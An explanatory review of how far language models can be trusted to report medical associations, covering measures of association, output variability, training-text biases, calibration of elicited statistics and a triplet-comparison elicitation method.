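# How reliable are language models as sources of medical associations?

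## What it means for a language model to hold a medical association

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers build it from an enormous collection of text that includes medical papers, encyclopaedias, patient forums and news, so it can answer questions about health. Many of these questions are about associations, such as whether smokers have worse lung function or how much more common lupus is in women than in men. An association here means a statistical relation between two patient characteristics in a stated population. It need not be causal. Yellowed fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, so cleaning the fingers would not reduce the risk of cancer.

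To say that a model "holds" an association is shorthand for describing a pattern in its answers. The model's billions of numerical settings aren't labelled with associations, so the model-implied association is whichever one best describes those answers, whether or not it is true of real patients. In at least one case, researchers have also found something inside the model that corresponds to the association. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct write short descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis. They traced the patient's gender largely to one middle layer of the network, at the last fragment of the disease's name. When they overwrote the activity there with activity from a sentence about a male patient, at double strength or more, every patient in the new descriptions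 was a man. Information about race was more scattered and harder to change.

### Measuring an association

Take an imaginary clinic with 1,040 adult patients, whose doctors want to know whether crowded housing goes with winter chest infections.

| Patients | Infected | Not infected | Odds of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, crowded home | 120 | 280 | 0.43 |
| All, uncrowded home | 80 | 560 | 0.14 |
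| Smokers, crowded home | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Smokers, uncrowded home | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Non-smokers, crowded home | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Non-smokers, uncrowded home | 60 | 480 | 0.125 |

The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Dividing the odds in crowded homes by the odds in uncrowded ones gives an odds ratio of 3. A value of 1 would mean no association, and a value below 1 would mean that crowding went with fewer infections. A correlation coefficient summarizes the same counts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation, and here it is 0.22. The same data can therefore give an odds ratio that sounds large and a correlation that sounds small, so anyone asking a model about an association has to specify which measure they want.

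The odds ratio of 3 is a marginal effect, which relates housing to infection without adjusting for anything else. But three quarters of this clinic's smokers live in crowded homes, against fewer than one in six of its non-smokers, and smokers catch more chest infections wherever they live, so smoking explains part of that association. Within each group, the odds ratio for crowding is 2. This is the partial effect, the association that remains with smoking held fixed, and regression models can estimate it with many variables held fixed at once. Marginal and partial odds ratios can also differ a little even when smoking is equally common in both kinds of housing. If someone asked a model for "the odds ratio between crowding and chest infection", both 2 and 3 would be correct for this clinic.

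Neither would be correct everywhere. In a second town with the same infection risk for each of the four kinds of patient, but where smokers make up two fifths of the residents in both crowded and uncrowded homes, the marginal odds ratio would be just under 2. The only difference between the towns is who lives where. In a ward where every patient smokes, smoking correlates with nothing. A statement of an association is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a population, and much of the difficulty in judging a model's answer comes from not knowing which population, if any, the answer describes.

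### How a model produces an answer

During training, a program shows the model stretches of text with the continuation hidden and adjusts its settings so that the true continuation becomes more probable. Afterwards the model responds to any prompt with a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

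Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number the user or developer sets. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "higher" a probability of 0.7 and "lower" 0.3 as the next word in a sentence about risk. These probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. The same model can therefore give opposite answers when asked the same question twice.

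A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains why and measures the effect. Computers round their sums, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly alters the total, and that order depends on what other requests the chip is handling. The team ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on several kinds of chip, with each test question processed alongside a changing set of others. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. So a model that puts nearly all its probability on smoking being bad for the lungs should keep giving that answer, and flips should occur where "higher" and "lower" are almost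 equally probable.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often a model's output changes when the same prompt is repeated. At temperature 0, about 24% of runs gave distinct outputs with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, and about 9% did with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. These figures count changes in wording as well as substance, so they overstate how often the medical content differs.

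### Steady answers and true answers

A model's answer is reliable if it stays the same when someone asks again, and valid if it is true of patients, so an answer can have either property without the other.

The best-known case of a consistent but wrong association comes from OpenAI's GPT-4. Ahsan and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Zack and colleagues that when the model wrote example patients with rheumatoid arthritis, it made 97% of them women. The real share is about 66%. Most patients are indeed women, and the model's answer hardly varies, but the implied odds are roughly 32 women to one man when the true odds are about two to one. Averaging over more answers would only estimate the 97% more precisely, because this is a shared error, one common to all the draws.

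In the opposite case, four runs of a model might put the marginal odds ratio for crowding in the imaginary clinic at 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 6. No single run is close to the true value of 3, but their geometric mean, the natural average for ratios, is exactly 3. Averaging repeated runs helps here because the errors fall on both sides of the truth. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell which case applies.

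Consistency may still be weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) tested small medical models on childhood hormone disorders, asking each question ten times and comparing how often a model gave its most frequent answer with how often it gave the correct one. As the temperature rose, one model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, became inconsistent faster on its wrong answers than on its right ones. This result covers only one model and one narrow specialty, and the GPT-4 case shows that a consistent answer can be far from the truth.

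### From text to association

A model's associations come mostly from what people have written. In Dolma, an open training collection, about 2.5 trillion of the roughly 3 trillion tokens come from general web pages, according to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025). Reddit supplies 89 billion and scientific papers from Semantic Scholar supply 70 billion. Some of the largest models train on some sort of patient data, but according to *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI research, only smaller models built for health records train on real treatments together with their outcomes. Most models therefore learn from how often things are written about together rather than how often they occur together.

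Reporting bias, a term *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) takes from Gordon and Van Durme, is the difference between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. People breathe constantly, for example, but seldom write about it. Even so, how often something is mentioned can be a useful clue to its size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that larger countries get more mentions in the training text of one OLMo model (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that picks the more-mentioned country as the larger one will often be right. A model might similarly judge a disease to be common because newspapers mention it often, though that study covered countries, not diseases.

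The first large attempts to compare medical text with medical reality date from 2024. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched 1.2 trillion tokens of text for 18 diseases and counted how often a word for race or gender appeared within 50 words of each mention. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of these terms, 45.7% were words for Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, and 37.7% were words for White people, who make up 58%. Part of the excess may come from counting "black" where it meant the colour. Part may come from writers' tendency to mention race when the patient is not white, which the researchers call the white default and which is another example of reporting bias.

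Hansen and colleagues compared these counts with real prevalence and with the patients GPT-4 described for each disease, and found that the text explained GPT-4's associations in only some cases. Black patients with hypertension were modestly overrepresented in the text but far more so in GPT-4's descriptions. GPT-4 also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, even though they were underrepresented in the text. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a few passages, or form it indirectly through a related factor such as poverty.

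Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), a team with several of the same members, got a different result in *Cross-Care*. They counted mentions in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte body of English text, and found that White was the most-mentioned group for 87 of 89 diseases. Differences in text, word lists and window lengths could all have contributed. Phrases such as "white blood cells" could also have added to the count for White, because the team tried software to separate race from colour but gave it up when the computing took too long. Mention counts are a rough measurement, and anyone who uses them to explain a model's behaviour should allow for that.

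*Cross-Care* tested two model families, Pythia and Mamba, whose only training text was the Pile. It measured the probability each model gave to sentences of the form "patients with this disease are usually from this group in America", then used these probabilities to rank the groups for each disease. It compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was near zero at every model size when the models' rankings were compared with real prevalence, which was available for only 15 of the diseases. It was usually higher when they were compared with the text counts, especially for gender, although the top racial group often differed between the models and the text. Well-known models of the time, including Llama 3 and Mistral, matched prevalence no better (the highest tau was 0.33), and further training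 on human preferences or medical text did not fix the mismatch. The top-ranked group also changed with the language of the sentence. Llama 2 models tended to rank Black patients first in English and Spanish and white patients first in Chinese and French, though every version of the sentence was about America.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested models on the abbreviations that doctors use in notes. The more often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning in the training text, the more often the models got it right, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. But frequency in the training text barely correlated with frequency in hospital notes (0.15). "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model with undisclosed training text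 that scored 96% overall, got it right. Larger LLaMA models also did better on rare terms, so scale makes up for some of the scarcity.

The same study looked at false associations, such as vaccines and autism. The models' answers depended mainly on the balance of the documents, not their number. Dolma contains an estimated 46,000 documents that support the vaccine claim, but these are 31% of the documents that take a side. The supporting share is 61% for fluoride and cancer, and 66% for magnet therapy and arthritis. None of the three models with public training text denied the fluoride claim or the magnet claim. Phrasing also mattered. General-purpose models endorsed false claims in 10% of answers when Jia and colleagues asked whether there was evidence, and in 31% when they phrased the question as if the claim were true.

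How far can bare counting go? Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a diagnostic program with no language model in its scoring. For each candidate diagnosis d it computes

score(d) = P(d) × P(x₁ | d) × P(x₂ | d) × …

where P(d) is how often the text mentions the diagnosis, and P(x | d) is the number of times symptom x appears near the diagnosis divided by the number of times the diagnosis appears at all. Multiplying in this way treats the symptoms as independent of one another once the diagnosis is known, which real symptoms are not. Even so, the program answered 46.7% of 719 five-option exam questions correctly, against 44.1% for the OLMo model trained on the same text and 20% for guessing. It would be tempting to conclude that the model is doing the same counting, but the two were right together on only 24.8% of questions, when unrelated methods with those scores would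 overlap on 20.6%. Co-occurrence is enough to produce performance at that level. It does not account for which questions the model gets right.

The newest evidence comes from *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), which compared how often prose names the conditions a drug treats (its indications) and the conditions that make it dangerous (its contraindications). Famous drugs get more coverage of both, so the researchers kept fame from skewing the comparison by computing an odds ratio within each of 574 drugs and then pooling the results. In Wikipedia and research abstracts together, the odds of a mention were 2.19 times as high for an indication as for a contraindication, compared with 1.05 times in official US drug labels.

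The models were more accurate on indications, which public prose covers better than contraindications. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their score on five-option questions about indications rose from 31.5% to 49.8%. Their score on contraindications never passed 27.2%, and guessing would score 20%. When Rayeed and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage that named the condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications, so the models could use a written warning when they had one. Missing text probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even on facts that Wikipedia names, the largest Qwen model got 84.2% of indications and 40.0% of contraindications right, perhaps because articles open with a drug's uses and leave its warnings to long lists further down. The link between training text and accuracy is also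 only a correlation, since the researchers measured public prose and not the exact text on which the models trained.

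## Asking the model directly for a health statistic or the size of an effect

The simplest way to find out what association a model has learned is to ask for it. For example, a researcher might ask for the odds ratio between crowded housing and chest infection. More often, researchers ask what share of a group has a condition, because they can look up the true figure in a survey. Two such answers can imply an association. If a model gives a diabetes prevalence of 20% for obese adults and 8% for other adults, the implied odds ratio is about 2.9.

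### From the prompt to the score

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions to eleven models. One question was what percentage of Americans reported in 2017–2018 that they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The model had to reply with an estimate and the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A program extracted these three numbers and marked any reply without them as invalid. In most invalid replies, the model declined to estimate or asked for clarification.

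The true value came from NHANES, a US government survey that interviews and physically examines a sample of the population. Hobor and colleagues calculated it from the raw records. They tried to choose statistics that don't appear word for word in publications, so that a model couldn't just repeat them. But the smoking figure is so basic that it may well have been published.

The error of a single estimate is easy to judge, but a single interval that misses the true value proves little, because even perfect 95% intervals miss one time in twenty. Researchers therefore calculate coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the doctors at the imaginary clinic know from their records how common nine conditions are among their patients. They ask a model to estimate each figure and give an 80% interval.

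| Condition | Model's estimate | Stated 80% interval | True share | Error ÷ interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 8% | 6–10% | 9% | 0.25 |
| Chronic bronchitis | 5% | 4–6% | 5.5% | 0.25 |
| Migraine | 15% | 12–18% | 17% | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 10% | 8–12% | 13% | 0.75 |
| Obesity | 30% | 25–35% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Depression | 8% | 6–10% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Back pain | 20% | 15–25% | 40% | 2.0 |
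| High blood pressure | 30% | 27–33% | 45% | 2.5 |
| High cholesterol | 20% | 17–23% | 38% | 3.0 |

Only the first three intervals contain the true share, so coverage is 3 out of 9, or 33%, when it should be about 80%. A model with low coverage is overconfident, because its intervals are too narrow for its errors. High coverage alone doesn't make the intervals useful, since a model that answered "0 to 100%" every time would have perfect coverage but give no information about the true share.

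### Results from eleven models

Hobor and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four sources. Two of them, NHANES and NCD-RisC, were about health. NCD-RisC gives figures for blood pressure, diabetes and weight by country. The other two were a personality survey and job-market data from the website Glassdoor. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, along with smaller or older ones.

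The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested. Opus's estimates were typically off by 23% of the true value and Haiku's by about 90%.

The researchers tested nine of the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much text a model generates before answering. Across these models, more reasoning made the intervals somewhat wider but didn't improve accuracy or coverage. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with its typical error falling from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. Other comparisons are hard to interpret because the models didn't answer the same questions at each setting. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner returned nothing usable 89% of the time at low effort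 because it used up its text allowance before answering.

The models did worst on the NHANES questions, where they tended to guess low, with a median estimate of 18.0% against a median true value of 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models fall back on low numbers when they are unsure about a health statistic. They also compared the models with a rule that answers 50% to every question. The models beat the rule 97.5% of the time on conditions affecting fewer than one person in five, but only 57.8% of the time on conditions affecting more than half. Part of that drop occurs because 50% is a very good guess for a condition that affects 55% of people, so the gap between the medians is better evidence that the models guess low.

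Underestimates like these distort some measures of association more than others. Suppose a condition affects 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and a model gives half of each figure. The ratio of the two risks is still 2, but the difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, and the odds ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.25. If the model halves only the figure for smokers, both groups appear to have a risk of 20% and the association disappears.

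Hobor and colleagues also tested whether web search helps, in a smaller experiment with 25 questions per source, and report results for four models. Answers with search were closer to the truth in only 39.8% of comparisons, and in only 25% on NHANES. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but on just 32 questions, too few to rule out chance. The researchers attribute the worse results to search disrupting models that are already accurate. That explanation fits Sonnet poorly, since its typical error at low effort in the main experiment was 80%, worse than GPT-5.2's.

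In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models against ten sets of US population data. They then gave GPT-4.1 web access and retested it on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. It scored zero on all of them again.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, got more encouraging results with 1,000 numerical forecasting questions drawn from the news, only 7% of them about science, health or the environment. Access to news articles generally helped, especially for weaker models, and more reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%. The type of question probably explains much of the difference from Hobor and colleagues' results. A news archive may contain last year's value of the number being forecast, but few web pages give the rate of a condition in a small subgroup of the population.

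### Correcting the intervals

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why the intervals are too narrow in *LLMs are Overconfident*. They gave small models rough-estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained 63% of answers when the prompt requested 90% intervals, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Their unconfirmed hypothesis is that each reply reflects only part of the range of values the model could consider plausible and leaves out the extremes. If so, a user could recover the full range by asking many times and combining the outer ends of the intervals.

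Hobor and colleagues corrected their intervals with conformal prediction, a method that needs no theory of the cause. It measures how badly a model's intervals have missed on questions with known answers, then widens new intervals accordingly. For each known question i, with estimate ŷ_i, an interval from l_i to u_i and true value y_i, it computes the score

s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i| / (u_i − l_i)

This is the error divided by the width of the interval, as in the last column of the table. The method then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

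k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Calling that score q̂, the corrected interval for a new question is

ŷ ± q̂ × (u − l)

The clinic has nine known answers and accepts a 20% miss rate, so k = (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 2.5. Suppose the doctors ask what share of patients had a chest infection last winter, and the model gives 12%, with an interval of 10–14%. That interval is 4 points wide, so the corrected one extends 2.5 × 4 = 10 points either side of 12%, from 2% to 22%. It contains the true figure of 19% (200 of 1,040 patients), but it is five times as wide as the original. Conformal prediction corrects the stated uncertainty but does not improve the estimate, which is still 12%.

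In the real experiment, Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to find q̂ and the rest to test the result. Coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, setting and source. The values of q̂ were typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as widening the intervals two to five times. But by their formula, the corrected interval extends q̂ times the original interval's full width on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide.

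Their recommended minimum of 15 known answers for each model and subject is also slightly too low. With 15 answers and a 95% target, k is 16, but there are only 15 scores. Using the largest score instead guarantees only about 94%, and guaranteeing 95% takes 19 answers.

That guarantee is an average over many questions, and it depends on the new questions being exchangeable with the known ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been in either set. If they aren't exchangeable, coverage can miss its target. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) used conformal prediction to build 90% intervals for a statistical program that predicts the results of clinical trials. Coverage on medical fields he had left out ranged from 77% to 95%, depending on the field. A clinic that calibrates a model on diabetes and asthma and then asks about a rare infection runs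 the same risk. The conditions that lack survey data are often the ones people write about least, so the model is likely to be worse at them than at the conditions used for calibration.

### How much data is a model's answer worth?

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with small samples of real data. Of its 178 questions, 74 came from NHANES. Fourteen of these were about everyone in the data, and the other 60 were about people who met one to three criteria. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The researchers chose the criteria at random, so few of the answers are likely to have been published.

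The model had to reply with a prior, a probability distribution for what it is reasonable to believe about a quantity before seeing the data. For an average weight, this might be a bell curve centred on 90 kg with a standard deviation of 5 kg. Renda and colleagues then picked a few people at random from the same group in the survey and checked whether the centre of the model's prior or the estimate from those people was closer to the true value.

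Over all three subject areas (health, jobs and company finance), they found a model's prior to be worth about five data points. That is not much. If a condition affects 40% of a group, a percentage based on five people has a standard error of 22 points. For health questions, they give more detail on OpenAI's o4-mini:

| | 5 people sampled | 10 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
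| Prior closer to the truth than the sample | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| Prior and sample together closer than the sample alone | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

By this count, o4-mini's health priors were as useful as data from between 10 and 20 people, which is better than the overall figure. They added nothing once the researchers had data on 30 people. But counting wins ignores how large the errors are and whether the prior was too narrow or too wide. On a score that includes both, o4-mini did best of the models on health questions but still 17% worse than a sample of five people.

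The other models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3.1, the smaller of which repeatedly confused units. Changing the instructions, the temperature or the amount of reasoning made little difference. Across the models, the priors tended to be too high, whereas Hobor and colleagues found estimates that were too low, even though both teams used the same NHANES survey. The two teams tested different models, and Renda and colleagues asked for averages such as weight and cholesterol as well as percentages, which may explain the discrepancy. Because the errors ran in both directions, a user can't correct a model's health statistics by always raising them or always lowering them.

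All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published OpenEstimate results for newer ones. On other questions, newer models are still overconfident. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models with 90% intervals, and no model's intervals contained the true answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. Much of the difference between these figures and the 9–44% in Hobor and colleagues' study is due to the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 took both tests, and its coverage was 43% in Hobor and colleagues' and 65–73% in Qin and Andriushchenko's, even though the target was lower in the second.

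### Asking for the effect itself

Koyun also asked language models directly for treatment effects, using 878 comparisons from clinical trials. Each model read a trial's registered plan and predicted the risk difference, which is the share of patients in the treatment group who had the outcome minus the share in the comparison group. Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals covered 70% of the true differences, and those of two smaller models covered 58–63%.

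Sonnet 5's estimates looked good at first. They had 57% less squared error than a rule that predicts the average effect every time. Koyun then removed the treatment's name and description from the prompt, and the model's estimates still had 46% less error than the rule. So most of its apparent skill came from the rest of the plan, such as the outcome being measured and the patients who could take part. Knowing the treatment reduced the remaining error by only a fifth:

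1 − (1 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.20

The true contribution is probably larger, because the rest of the plan often reveals the type of drug. Another Claude model guessed the drug's class correctly from that text 45% of the time. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in most tests of direct queries. A model can give a reasonable effect size for smoking and lung function just by knowing how large effects in lung research usually are.

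In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked models for regression coefficients, which are partial effects. Even at temperature 0, the three larger models, including GPT-5.4, gave coefficients that varied across 25 runs. The researchers also added a variable unrelated to the outcome to a prompt about household spending. Its coefficient should have been zero and the others should not have changed, but the estimates from three of the four models moved further from the true values, while GPT-5.4's moved closer. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models' stated 95% intervals covered 90–100% of the coefficients on diabetes data and 10–40% on breast cancer data.

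### When a direct answer is useful

Direct queries are easy to run, and anyone can check the answer against a survey. The intervals are also more useful than their coverage suggests, because narrower intervals tend to accompany more accurate predictions. In Koyun's test, the quarter of Sonnet 5's predictions with the narrowest intervals had an average error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for all its predictions. Renda and colleagues likewise found that narrower priors were more accurate on health questions, though not consistently in the other two areas. A user might reasonably trust predictions with narrow intervals more than those with wide ones, without believing the stated confidence level of either.

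Models are probably more reliable on the direction of an association than on its size. A model that gives half the true rate of a disease for both smokers and non-smokers still ranks the two groups correctly. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups in the prompt, Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases, so the model was responding to which group got the treatment. That test doesn't measure how often the predicted direction is right, and the studies above mostly score sizes. *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) checks models against the directions of 32 published associations and leaves out the sizes because they vary between populations.

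A stated number may also come from a single source. If a model repeats the odds ratio from one study of hospital patients, the number describes patients at that hospital, adjusted for whatever variables the study controlled for. Asking again would produce the same number without adding evidence. Such recall is hard to detect. Koyun looked for it in Llama 3.1 70B, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the model's training data ended. Naming the treatment reduced the error by 1% on those trials and by 10% on earlier ones, but both figures are too uncertain to show that recall explains the difference.

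Plečko and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether stated probabilities reflect associations at all. They scored models from 0, for an uninformed guess, to 100, for answers indistinguishable from the real data. On 63 tasks about people described by two to five characteristics, a rule that gave everyone the overall average scored 46, above every model they tried, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, even though the rule contains no associations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule uses the true average and the models had to guess it. A model could get the differences between groups right and still score below the rule because its estimates were too low for every group.

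They also questioned the open models in two ways. One prompt asked for the probability that a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The other asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used it, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". On questions with one characteristic, the best model scored 41 when asked for the probability, while no model scored above 22 on the yes-or-no version. At least for that model, the stated probabilities differed from those implied by its yes-or-no answers and were closer to the truth.

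## Inferring associations from comparisons between patients

A model's stated figures can differ from the figures that its simpler answers imply, so a researcher can instead infer the figures from those answers. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues, 2026) does this with triplet questions, which ask whether a patient more closely resembles one or the other of two patients.

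Suppose Patient 1 has slightly weak lungs, Patient 2 has slightly strong ones, and Patient 3's lung strength is a little closer to Patient 1's. A model should match Patient 3 with Patient 1. The researcher then adds a very good result from a different lung test for Patient 3 only. If the model's answers link the two tests, this result can change the match to Patient 2. The implied association is stronger if a more modest result is enough to change the match.

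Kabus and colleagues give two main reasons for avoiding direct queries. A stated correlation may repeat a single publication rather than draw on many, and the model may not use the same number when it later makes a decision. They argue that researchers should measure a model's behaviour, as in an experiment, rather than rely on what it reports. Triplet questions come from psychology, where researchers use them to map which concepts people find similar. The method also works on a large scale. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 triplet answers from each of 77 models and compared the resulting maps with human ones.

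### The question and the grid

The prompt begins by telling the model that it is a specialist in lung disease or in multiple sclerosis. It explains that all values are z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations above or below the population average. Three patients follow, for example:

| | Airflow (FEV1) | Gas transfer (DLCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −0.5 | missing |
| Patient 2 | 0.5 | missing |
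| Patient 3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

FEV1 is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second. DLCO measures how easily gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The prompt then instructs the model to infer the two missing values and answer with one character, 1 or 2. It also states that clinical variables tend to be highly correlated.

Patients 1 and 2 stay the same while Patient 3's two values each vary from −1.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, giving 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. Kabus and colleagues collected three answers for each combination, and up to six if the first three disagreed. They then swapped the two measurements, so that all three patients had a gas transfer value and only Patient 3 had an airflow value.

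They applied the method to nine lung measurements in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking, and to eight measurements in multiple sclerosis, which gave 64 pairs. They mainly used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and repeated the analysis with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The analysis with the larger model took 52,545 requests, about 820 per pair, or a little over an hour and a half at the team's speed of nine requests a second on one chip. The full grid in both directions would have needed at least 86,400 answers, so either some grids were smaller than the description suggests or the team counted requests differently.

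The prompt defines zero only as the "population mean", so it isn't clear which population the answers describe. Doctors usually calculate lung z-scores relative to healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and they regard a value below about −1.64 as abnormal. If the model's answers follow this convention, every patient in the grid has normal airflow and gas transfer, and the resulting correlation describes healthy people, although the study is about COPD.

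### From answers to a correlation

Kabus and colleagues summarize the answers with logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that take one of two values:

P(answer is 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x + b₂y)))

Here x is Patient 3's value for the measurement that all three patients have, and y is the value that only Patient 3 has. A program fits b₀, b₁ and b₂ to the observed answers. The two answers are equally likely along the straight line b₀ + b₁x + b₂y = 0 on the grid.

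The tilt of that line depends on the slope ratio, b₂ / b₁. If the ratio is 0.6, an extra standard deviation of gas transfer affects the choice as much as an extra 0.6 standard deviations of airflow. Random inconsistency in the answers has little effect on the ratio because it shrinks b₁ and b₂ by about the same proportion.

A single slope ratio is not yet a correlation. It also depends on the units and on how much each measurement counts in the model's choices. The team therefore multiplies the ratio R₁ from the original questions by the ratio R₂ from the swapped ones and takes the square root:

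r̂ = ±√(R₁ × R₂)

The estimate has the same sign as the two ratios. If R₁ is 0.6 and R₂ is 0.8, the estimate is √0.48, or 0.69. Multiplying the ratios cancels the units and any general emphasis on one measurement. For example, if airflow counts twice as much as gas transfer in every choice, one ratio halves and the other doubles, so their product stays the same. However, the estimate can exceed 1, and the formula has no solution when the two ratios have opposite signs, a case for which the paper gives no rule.

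The fit also supplies a standard error for each coefficient, which measures how much the coefficient would vary if the researchers collected the answers again. Kabus and colleagues convert these into a standard error for the correlation with the delta method, a common approximation for carrying uncertainty through a formula. If the two fits are independent and e₁ and e₂ are the standard errors of the ratios as fractions of their size, the result is

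SE(r̂) ≈ (|r̂| / 2) × √(e₁² + e₂²)

With an error of 5% in each ratio, an estimate of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.74.

In the real data, the share of "2" answers rose or fell smoothly across the grid, and the fitted lines followed the answers well. The three airflow measurements correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.73, and FEV1 correlated with DLCO at 0.72. Associations in multiple sclerosis were weaker. The largest was 0.40, between the time a patient takes to walk 25 feet and the volume of damaged tissue on a brain scan. These are model-implied associations, and the good fit is not evidence that they hold in patients.

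### Stability checks

For comparison, Kabus and colleagues asked for each correlation directly, 50 times per pair. The standard deviation of the direct answers was typically between 0.1 and 0.3. For fine-particle air pollution and total lung capacity, the answers formed two clusters, one positive and one negative. The confidence intervals from the triplet method were much narrower, and the team concluded that triplet estimates are less noisy.

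That comparison favours the triplet method because it compares the spread of single answers with the uncertainty of a fit to hundreds of answers. If direct answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 50 has a standard error of 0.2 / √50, or 0.028, about the same as in the example above. The average of 820 would have a standard error of 0.007. So a researcher who can run the hundreds of queries needed for the triplet method could also get a very precise average from direct queries. The spread of single answers matters more to someone who asks only once.

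The prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the type of question. The direct prompt told the model to reason carefully, recall particular studies and weigh conflicting evidence, while the triplet prompt asked for a single digit. The direct prompt's instructions probably increased the variation.

A narrow triplet interval could hide the kind of disagreement that the pollution answers revealed. If half of a model's triplet answers implied that pollution and lung capacity rise together and the other half implied the opposite, the effects of y would cancel in the fit, and the estimate would be close to zero with a fairly small standard error. The split is easy to see in fifty direct answers.

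Kabus and colleagues then described different populations in the prompt, such as a clinic for long-term smokers or a rural obesity clinic, and gave average values for smoking, pollution and body weight. The triplet estimates changed more between populations than the direct answers did. The team counts this as an advantage, partly because their later search for causes needs estimates that vary. Real correlations differ between populations, but there was no patient data to check these changes against. Shifting the averages of two linearly related variables doesn't change their correlation, so the changes must have come from something else in the descriptions or from a nonlinear relation.

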